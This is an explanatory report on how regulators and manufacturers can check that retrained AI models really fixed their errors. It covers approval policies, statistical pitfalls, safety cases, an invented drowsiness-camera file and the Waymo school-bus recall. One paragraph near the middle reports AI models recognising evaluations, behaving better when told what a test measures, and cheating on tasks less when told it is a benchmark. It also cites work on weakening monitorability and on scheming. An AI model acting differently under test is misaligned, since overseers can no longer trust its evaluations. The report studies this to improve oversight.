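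Updates that add a new category are especially risky. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of categories from 500 to 1,000, the classifications of 8.05% of the photographs from the original 500 went from right to wrong. Something similar could happen if a driver camera that chose between "awake" and "drowsy" gained a third answer, "eyes not visible". *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes protecting the gap in score between the right answer and its nearest rival for the old categories, but the network may then learn the new category badly.

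### Testing many updates

Suppose a team makes 20 retrained versions, none of them any better than the original, and tests each one independently. Its rule wrongly accepts a useless update 5% of the time, which is a common standard. Then

chance of accepting at least one = 1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of retrained models that are no safer than the ones they replace. A team that tests 20 such models will, on average, accept one without anyone cheating. A company that retrains every month will produce 20 models in less than two years.

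Collecting new test images for each version doesn't change the 64%, since the calculation already assumes independent tests. Reusing the same images creates a further problem, because developers see which changes raised the score and build on them, including changes that only helped with quirks of those images. After enough rounds, the model fits the test set even though it never trained on it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) attributes this problem to each test result influencing the next version. HUDD caused the same problem more directly by using test errors to choose training images.

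In the earlier comparison on 10,000 images, the new version repaired 60 errors and introduced 40, a net gain of 20. Suppose a developer instead trained 20 versions that were no better than the old one, each disagreeing with it on 100 images, with repairs and new errors equally likely. The luckiest version would show a net gain of about 19 on average. A regulator who saw only that version's results couldn't distinguish it from the real improvement.

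In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often an update only appears to improve a model. Sunaryono picked the best of several candidate updates on one set of data, accepted it if it beat the current model's score on that same data, and then checked each accepted update on data held out from the start. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. Of the updates that had seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that had seemed to gain more than two points.

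The proposed remedy divides the labelled data into three parts. The program chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain, near the bottom of the range that chance would allow, exceeds a set minimum. This lowered the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection, and to zero in the 12 medical tasks. But more than a third of the very small gains were real, and a strict rule will reject many of those too. The experiments also mostly used decision trees and similar models, so the percentages may not apply to a neural network that analyses faces.

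### Error budgets and locked test sets

A company that expects to test 20 updates can keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5% by allowing each test a 0.25% chance instead of 5%. The overall chance is then 4.9%. To keep the same chance of recognising a real improvement (80%, say), the company needs slightly more than twice as many test images per update.

That is somewhat wasteful, because successive versions of a model are usually similar and tend to pass or fail together. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* describes procedures that account for this similarity. In the paper's experiments, these procedures guarded against overfitting to the test set and approved more of the good updates than earlier methods did.

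Another approach is to limit what the developers learn from each test. An outside laboratory can hold the images, run each version and reply only "pass" or "fail". The developers learn far less about the test images from twenty such replies than from twenty lists of failed images. In a less strict version, the laboratory reports a score, but only when it beats the previous best by a set amount. Either way, the developers need a separate collection of failures to learn from, because they can't see which test images failed. The FDA lets the company choose the method but expects it to explain how it will control reuse of the test data.

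The company can also replace the test set regularly, which stops developers from learning it but makes scores harder to compare. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, give an example in which a model scores 0.6 on one test set and its successor scores 0.8 on the next. That could be a large improvement. It could also mean that the second set was easier, and the old model would have scored 0.8 on it as well. Burgon and colleagues, who work at the FDA, separate the two effects like this:

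learning = new version's score on the new test − old version's score on the new test

potential = old version's score on the old test − old version's score on the new test

The change a company would normally report is learning minus potential. In the example, if the old model also scores 0.8 on the new test set, then learning is zero and potential is −0.2, so the whole gain came from the change of test set. A third measure, retention, averages the new version's scores on earlier test sets, giving the most recent ones the most weight. Low retention suggests that the new version has lost some of what earlier versions learned, although this matters less if the older sets represent patients the device is no longer used on.

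The measures were tested on a network that looks for disease in chest X-rays, while the mix of patients and X-ray equipment changed from one update to the next. In the experiment with the fastest changes, the highest score came at the update where potential was lowest. The patients had become easier to diagnose, and a company looking only at the score might have concluded that this was its best update.

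### Small losses that add up

A regulator usually can't require every update to be better in every way, because test results are noisy and a useful change may slightly reduce accuracy somewhere. It therefore allows an update to perform worse by up to a set margin. But as the intensive care alarm example showed, quality can decline over successive updates if each version only has to come within the margin of the last one. Drug researchers worried about the same problem when they tested each new drug against the previous one, and named it bio-creep.

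Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software. Each simulated model had a sensitivity and a specificity, the two measures reported for the lung-scan reader. An update was acceptable if neither figure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one of them rose. The researchers then compared six policies for deciding on updates:

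- The regulator keeps the first model and allows no updates.
- It approves every update.
- It compares each update with the original model.
- It compares each update with the version now in use.
- It compares each update with every version approved so far, and allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds.
- It does the same, but the allowance grows whenever a version proves clearly better than the last one to do so.

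In one simulation, the company kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each trade looks reasonable by itself, but after two of them both measures have fallen. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. In a third, each proposal was four points better on both measures. The table gives the results for sensitivity, and those for specificity were nearly identical.

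| Policy | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals | Average sensitivity over time, improving proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with all earlier versions, fixed allowance | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
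| Compare with all earlier versions, growing allowance | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing each update with the current version let the model decline gradually, by about seven points over roughly nine approved updates, but the same policy performed best when the proposals were mixed. Comparing with the original did badly in the mixed case because the original was weak, so a version well below the best one could still pass. The two strictest policies did well in both cases but were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement, patients under these policies had a model that was on average about four points less sensitive than if the regulator had approved everything.

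The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the last one would probably have prevented the slide in either simulation, but updates could still lose earlier gains. In the imaginary intensive care example, with a permitted loss of three points, suppose the original alarm detects 90% of emergencies and the first update detects 96%. Later updates detect 94%, 92%, 90% and 88%, each with slightly fewer false alarms. All of them pass, because none is more than three points worse than its predecessor or the original, yet hospitals end up with an alarm eight points worse than the first update. Feng and colleagues' rule would reject the 92% version, because it is four points worse than the best earlier one.

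According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator, the NMPA, has companies that retrain on new data compare the result's performance with that of the last registered version. If the difference is statistically significant, the company has to file for review. Otherwise it can manage the change itself. Because the reference changes only when the regulator registers a new version, a series of small losses will eventually show up, provided the test is large enough. With separate sets of 300 patients, a fall from 90% to 86% would not be significant. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to prefer small tests. A minimum sample size would remove that incentive.

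All of these policies work best when the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed so much that the ranking of the models kept reversing. In that simulation, the policy with the fixed allowance approved updates that looked good only at the time and ended at 63.3% sensitivity, while the original model, left unchanged, ended at 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules meant to limit errors while the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

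### Tests that no longer match real use

Test results may not hold outside the conditions in which the test data were collected. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu and Wu, 2024) tested models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. It measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen sick patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At hospitals the models had not seen before, AUC fell by as much as 0.18. Retraining on images from the new hospital raised it by up to 0.23. Retraining can therefore help, but a large gain at one hospital is evidence only about that hospital. A company would have to test the retrained model at other hospitals before offering it to them.

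Conditions also change over time in the same place. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan, Bates and colleagues, 2025) reviews how medical models decline after release. It describes research in which models stayed useful for more than a year after training but gradually got worse. Cross-validation, a popular method that divides one dataset into parts and tests on each in turn, was a poor guide to this decline, as one would expect when all the parts come from the same period. A better method is to hold back the most recent data for testing.

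If a model's performance has declined since approval, a true claim that retraining improved it can be misleading. Suppose a model detected 90% of cases when the regulator approved it, slipped to 80% because hospitals bought new scanners, and detects 85% after retraining. The company can honestly report an improvement of five percentage points over the version in use, but the device is still worse than the one the regulator approved.

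Retraining can also fix an error as it appears in the test without fixing its cause. Suppose the drowsiness camera keeps missing sleeping drivers in sunglasses, and the team adds several hundred pictures of such drivers to the training data. The network can reduce its training errors by learning to recognise closed eyes through dark lenses, or by learning that sunglasses mean "drowsy", which is much easier. If the test also contains only sleeping drivers in sunglasses, the network will score close to 100% either way. But if it has learned to rely on sunglasses, it would also sound the alarm for most alert drivers who wear them.

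To tell them apart, the team needs test pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as alert drivers wearing the same sunglasses, but it has to think of the shortcut before it can choose those pictures. The team should also vary everything that should not affect the answer, including the frames, the seats and the time of day.

Drawing the test conditions at random removes part of this burden. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI system that analyses studies of whether two medicines deliver their active substance to the body in the same way. Its makers update it repeatedly and test each update on simulated studies. Twelve updates declared different medicines equivalent too often, but only at study sizes between those on a fixed list. A test using only that list would have missed the problem. Randomly drawn scenarios exposed it,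 and the makers rejected all twelve updates. For the camera, this would mean drawing head angles from the whole range instead of always testing at 0, 30 and 60 degrees.

Unlike a camera's network, a general-purpose AI model can recognise a test and may act differently in one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor them are weakening. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recognising a test doesn't always raise the score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable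 real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a right one. A small, tentative experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how this could distort a comparison between two versions of a model. The older version of another Anthropic model cheated on a task in 57% of runs and the newer one in 34%. When the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the figures were 53% and 7%, so the apparent improvement doubled from 23 percentage points to 46. Companies that make such models therefore also need evidence from real use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside its fixed tests.

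## How are the records assembled into an argument a regulator can check?

A manufacturer that has guarded against all these problems will have error logs, test reports, lists of regressions and minutes of meetings. In a safety case, it sets out which result supports which conclusion. The regulator can then look for weaknesses in that reasoning instead of having to reconstruct it from the records, which could take weeks.

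### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases follow a model of reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. The claim is what the manufacturer wants the regulator to believe, for example that a retrained drowsiness camera misses fewer drivers whose heads are turned. The evidence might be a test in which misses fell from 20% to 8%. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because the test drivers resemble the people who buy the car. Engineers often diagram these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

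A safety case should also state the doubts about it, which engineers call defeaters. One kind, a rebuttal, is evidence that a claim is false, such as field reports of the new camera missing drivers with turned heads. The other kind, an undercutting challenge, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if all the test drivers were under 30, the test wouldn't show whether the camera is better for older people. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

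Hawkins shows how this works with an insulin pump. The makers first list low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection as hazards. When they look for challenges to their own argument, they find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so they add that hazard and a claim about it. They rebut another challenge, that patients might modify the pump, with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. When they can neither amend the argument to address a challenge nor rebut it, they can give reasons for confidence in the doubtful item, rely on a measure such as user training, or monitor the pump in use for signs that the doubt was justified.

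### The AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the stop-sign detector as their example. The method has six stages, and each ends with an argument template that the team fills in with its own evidence. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians.

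| Stage | What the team does | What to redo after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out how the component could contribute to a hazard, and what it must do to prevent that | Check whether the errors revealed a new hazard |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Add any condition that the errors exposed |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks data for development, internal testing and verification | Justify and check the new data, and replace verification data that developers have seen |
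| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, chooses one and logs the reasons | Everything |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the chosen model on hidden data | Everything, including conditions that the retraining was not meant to change |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model on the real hardware, tests the whole system and plans monitoring | Everything |

AMLAS explicitly requires the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update. The team decides how many of the earlier stages to repeat, so the right-hand column is a reasonable interpretation of the method for a model retrained on its errors.

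Labels need version numbers as much as models do. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for retinal images that made 30% fewer errors when three specialists decided its labels jointly than when the same three took a majority vote. A manufacturer that changed its labelling rules between versions could mistake an improvement of that size for the result of better training, so it should score both versions against the same labels.

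New problems can appear at the deployment stage. Because converting a network for a car's chip can alter its outputs, Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the final hardware. They also describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly find cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had foreseen this hazard at the design stage, so the team returned to the original hazard analysis after it was discovered.

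AMLAS is designed to show that one model meets its requirements, so a file on retraining has to add a comparison with the old model and a list of regressions. There is little evidence yet that the method makes products safer. Teams have applied it to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and pedestrian braking, which shows that it is usable, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works.

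### A complete file for the drowsiness camera

Everything in the following example file is invented. The manufacturer wants to replace version 4.1 of its drowsiness-detection network with version 4.2. The car also has a steering sensor that sounds an alarm when the driver starts to weave. If the alarm sounds after the camera has reported that the driver is alert, the car saves a short clip, with the owner's consent, for two people to review.

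| Record | Date (2026) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Error log | 2 March to 31 May | 212 confirmed misses by version 4.1 in about 177,000 hours of driving |
| Hazard link | 5 June | After a miss, a sleeping driver gets no alarm from the camera, and the car may leave its lane |
| Root causes | 18 June | Turned head hides an eye (96), reflections on sunglasses (71), both (27), unexplained (18). Reviewers: a vision engineer, a safety engineer and an outside sleep doctor |
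| Acceptance criteria | 1 July | Four pass marks, lodged with the approval authority |
| Added training data | July and August | 4,000 clips of turned heads, to show partly hidden eyes. 3,000 clips of sunglasses, half with alert drivers, so the network can't learn that sunglasses mean "drowsy". 2,500 ordinary clips, to limit forgetting |
| Versions | 4 September | Training data 8, labelling guide 5, training code 4.2.0, model 4.2. The file also lists the old versions: data 7, guide 5, code 4.1.3, model 4.1 |
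| Test results | 14 to 18 September | Both models on 10,000 clips of drowsy drivers and 2,000 hours of alert driving, held by an outside laboratory |
| Rollback plan | 25 September | Each car keeps version 4.1 and can return to it the next time it starts. In a trial, 50 cars did so within 26 hours |
| Monitoring plan | 25 September | Release to 1,000 cars first, with a monthly count of confirmed misses |

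In one error log entry, from 6.12 a.m. on 14 April, the driver was travelling at 104 km/h with low sun from the left and his head turned 64 degrees. His eyes were closed for 2.8 seconds, but version 4.1 classified him as awake.

The acceptance criteria require the new version to:

- miss fewer than 4% of drowsy episodes overall, with 95% confidence
- miss no more than half as many as the old version with turned heads, and likewise with sunglasses
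- miss at most 0.3 percentage points more than the old version on ordinary views, with 95% confidence
- give fewer than 3 false alarms per 100 hours, with 95% confidence.

| Driver's view | Share of drowsy episodes | Clips | Misses, version 4.1 | Misses, version 4.2 | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 6,000 | 60 (1.0%) | 66 (1.1%) | 18 | 24 |
| Head turned | 12% | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 160 (8%) | 255 | 15 |
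| Sunglasses | 6% | 1,500 | 450 (30%) | 180 (12%) | 290 | 20 |
| Both | 2% | 500 | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 61 | 11 |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | 10,000 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 624 | 70 |

False alarms rose from 40 to 46, or 2.3 per 100 hours, with an upper 95% limit of about 2.9.

Reviewers watched all 70 regressions. In 38 of them, version 4.2 sounded the alarm less than a second too late to count, and the team accepted these. The other 32 remain open. Of these, 23 had no common cause, and nine, all ordinary views, showed the same man, whose eyelids don't close fully when he dozes.

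The file lists three remaining unsafe conditions: sunglasses combined with a turned head, eyelids that don't close fully, and whatever caused the 18 unexplained misses. The steering sensor is meant to cover all three. The car also displays a warning when the camera can't see the driver's eyes for five seconds.

### Five claims and their weak points

The manufacturer's overall claim is that version 4.2 is safer than version 4.1 and safe enough to use. The manufacturer needs five smaller claims to support it.

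The team claims to have identified the causes of the errors. Its evidence is the clusters of similar misses and the three reviewers' agreement about them. But if most of the drivers in sunglasses were driving at dawn, the low light might be the real cause and the sunglasses a coincidence. The team could test this by filming the same volunteers in the same light with and without sunglasses. If the misses largely disappear when the glasses come off, the glasses are the cause. The 18 unexplained misses would still leave some doubt.

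The claim that the new version handles those causes rests on the test results, in which misses fell from 20% to 8% with turned heads and from 30% to 12% with sunglasses. These are large improvements, but a regulator should ask where the clips came from. If the same crew filmed the new training clips and the test clips on the same track, the network may have adapted to that track's lighting. Clips from customers' cars, recorded after training finished on 4 September, would be a much better test.

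The manufacturer also has to show that nothing important got worse, and here the file fails. On ordinary views, the miss rate rose by 0.1 percentage points. If every clip counts as independent evidence, the upper 95% limit on the rise is about 0.28 points, just inside the permitted 0.3. But nine of the 42 clips on which the versions disagreed show one man. Suppose the other 33 show 33 different people. Counting by driver, the calculation becomes

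upper limit = 0.10% + 1.645 × √(33 + 9²) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.39%

That is over the limit. The criterion specified a confidence level but not how to treat several clips of one driver, and the manufacturer can't fairly choose the lenient method now. The manufacturer needs a new test with one ordinary clip from each of several thousand drivers. It should also recruit people whose eyelids don't close fully, since version 4.2 may be much worse for them as a group.

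The manufacturer cites two things to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable: the overall miss rate of 3.4%, below the 4% limit, and the steering sensor. The miss rate depends on the assumption that only 2% of drowsy drivers wear sunglasses and turn their heads. If that share is 4% and ordinary views make up 78%, the overall rate is 4.1% and the new version fails. The manufacturer could address this by measuring the share in recordings of drowsy customers, including clips that the steering sensor did not select. It should also test the camera and the sensor together, because they may miss the same people. The warning display offers little protection, since a driver who is already asleep won't read it. The manufacturer still has to justify the 4% limit, perhaps by comparison with other systems on the market.

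Finally, the manufacturer claims that it would notice if the fix failed. The first 1,000 cars should drive a total of about 30,000 hours a month. Version 4.1 had about 36 confirmed misses in that much driving, and if the test results hold, version 4.2 should have about 20. Under the plan, the manufacturer reopens the safety case if the count reaches 27 in any month. If retraining had achieved nothing, the count would reach 27 in about 95% of months. If retraining worked as well as the test suggests, false alarms would occur in about 8% of months, which seems acceptable.

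However, the count includes only misses that the steering sensor catches. A car with lane-keeping assistance steers itself between the lines, so its driver can sleep without the car weaving. The original error log has the same gap. One remedy is to store clips from long journeys with lane-keeping switched on, have a larger network examine them later, and send the suspicious ones to human reviewers.

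### Making the records trustworthy

The file is only useful if the regulator can trust its dates. A manufacturer could write the acceptance criteria after seeing the results and backdate them. To show that it didn't, it can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. An outside timestamping service then signs the fingerprint together with the date. Anyone can later recalculate the fingerprint and check that the document is the one that existed on that day.

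A timestamp doesn't prove that there was only one such document. A manufacturer could timestamp twenty sets of criteria in July and submit whichever set its model passed in September. In the invented file, the manufacturer avoided this suspicion by lodging the criteria with the authority. For records too numerous to lodge, it can include each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. If it also sends the latest fingerprint to the authority every week, the authority can detect whether an old entry was later removed or rewritten. These measures don't prove that an entry is true, because someone can record a false head angle on the right day.

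A regulator may also suspect that the model did not come from the data and code in the file. Reproducible training helps address this. The manufacturer keeps the data, code, software libraries, settings and random starting values so that an assessor can train the model again. An exact copy is hard to get because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The assessor may therefore have to train several copies and check that the submitted model's scores fall within their range. If the submitted model does much better than all of them, test images may have leaked into its training. Yan and colleagues found that equally accurate networks can make different errors, so the list of regressions has to come from the exact model that will go into the cars.

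An independent assessor can check a random sample of the records against the original clips. If one entry in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrong entry about 96% of the time. Hawkins and colleagues say that more critical models should have more independence, ranging from separate data to separate teams or organisations. For a component whose failure can kill, an assessor from outside the company seems a modest requirement. But if the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for the authority to choose and the manufacturer to pay.

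### Confirmation bias

People trying to show that a product is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't and notice evidence that supports their case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a 2014 mailing list post under the heading *The Next Accident Awaits*, she wrote that this confirmation bias had made most of the published safety cases she had seen incorrect, and that it affects reviewers too. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research which found that it may be impossible to produce a case free of the bias. Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the Nimrod crash, recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, he said that the military's system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

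Some leading supporters of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Hawkins replies that the fault lies in how people prepare safety cases, especially when they write them after the design is finished. He wants developers to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, and to record the challenges and answers where readers can consult them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also proposes a countercase, a full argument that the product is unsafe. For the drowsiness camera, a countercase would probably start with the 24 regressions on ordinary views and then cite the man with the half-closed eyelids.

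This is a good reply only if the right people look for the doubts. Developers who want to release version 4.2 can easily fill a page with doubts they already know how to dismiss. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for doubts can itself suffer from confirmation bias. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release should therefore write the countercase.

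*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed to the state of the field. They also worried that publishing criticism might discourage companies from sharing their safety cases. A regulator with the power to demand safety cases wouldn't have to rely on companies sharing them voluntarily.

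Leveson's objection about staffing is harder to answer. Reviewing a different argument from every company takes many experts. She reported that Norway had about 100 highly trained people overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also pointed out that civil aviation, with one of the best safety records, relied on prescriptive rules, and that few objective studies had compared such rules with company-specific arguments. For retrained models, a regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring every manufacturer to submit the same tables of results and regressions. Junior staff or software could check the tables, and experts could review the arguments about what they mean.

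### Updating the case after release

A safety case can become wrong without anyone changing the product, for example if a new style of sunglasses becomes popular. Researchers have therefore worked on dynamic safety cases, which change as evidence arrives from the field. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a life cycle for automated vehicles in which field evidence is the main reason to revise the argument, though new laws and standards can also prompt a revision.

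*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adjusts the confidence in a claim while the product is in use. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, after r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

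Suppose version 4.2 goes on sale and its count stays below the threshold for eight months. Belief that the fix works is then 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2. If the count crosses the threshold in the ninth month, the formula lowers belief only to 0.73, so a regulator might see little cause for alarm. The 2026 method avoids this by treating the claim as refuted as soon as a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold. If version 4.3 replaces version 4.2, uncertainty should start again at 1.

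Confidence figures, such as a belief of 0.8, look more precise than they are. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results in practice, because proponents usually support their method only with an example that produces a plausible answer. A regulator can check the count of misses and its threshold more easily than a confidence figure.

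Immediate refutation also creates a practical problem, because a refuted claim leaves the safety argument incomplete while the cars are still on the road. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* says that a vehicle in use should never be without a valid safety argument. The manufacturer can reduce this problem by setting the threshold well below a dangerous number of misses. The camera's threshold is 27 misses, and version 4.1 would be expected to produce 36, so when the case reopens, the new version will probably still be no worse than 4.1. The manufacturer then has time to investigate before deciding whether to roll back.

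Other researchers want to automate more of the work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework that links design, monitoring and updates so that software can regenerate the safety case as the system changes. This could remove a lot of clerical work, such as replacing an old test result everywhere it appears. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists serious obstacles: there is more live data than people can handle, it is hard to restructure an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and common standards are lacking. Automation also can't explain every change in the data. If the camera's count reaches 27 in July, someone still has to find out whether the fix has failed or more drivers are wearing sunglasses because the month is sunny.

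## What has happened when a regulator checked a claimed fix?

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is investigating whether Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, fixed a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo told the agency that it had corrected the fault by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after that date. In its recall report, Waymo describes the fix as a software update and doesn't mention retraining, but the agency has to judge it on the same kind of evidence as a retrained model.

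### How an update created the fault

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing near children who were getting off.

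NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after seeing a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been others.

The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District (ISD) in Texas to review footage from its own bus cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem. By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations since the school year began in August.

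Waymo's engineers had meanwhile found a cause, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were already programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

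This was a regression, since the feature for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed prediction, a different part of the software. Waymo doesn't say whether that change came from training or from hand-written code.

### The remedy and the recall

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The release also included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo doesn't describe.

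In the recall report, Waymo says it released the software "following successful validation", but gives no pass mark, number of test cases or error rate for either version. Waymo didn't need NHTSA's approval to release the remedy.

Waymo told Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

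Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem. The last of the 19 recorded violations happened on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the update then, so some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software. The district had good reason to complain, since Waymo's letter had led it to believe the problem was solved, but only violations after 17 November can count against the finished update.

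On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus. The school district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, said the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

NHTSA was also pressing Waymo. On 24 November, the head of the agency's defects office asked in an email whether the company had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said it believed its recent updates were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

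The formal report followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Recall 25E084 therefore required no further work. It recorded that the old software was defective and that Waymo considered the problem fixed.

### Later violations and other possible causes

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

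The purpose of the session suggests that Waymo was looking into a second problem. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the apparent goal was to improve how the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. The Verge reported that Waymo's chief safety officer later told a Senate hearing that the company was collecting data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions" and developing further fixes, some of them already in the software. Waymo could use such data to retrain a network that recognises bus lights, but it hasn't said that it did. The recall report describes a different fault, in which a car stops or slows for a bus and then wrongly decides to move. The remedy as described would not correct a failure to recognise the flashing lights.

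On 12 January 2026 a third cause appeared when a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, gave a wrong answer. A Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

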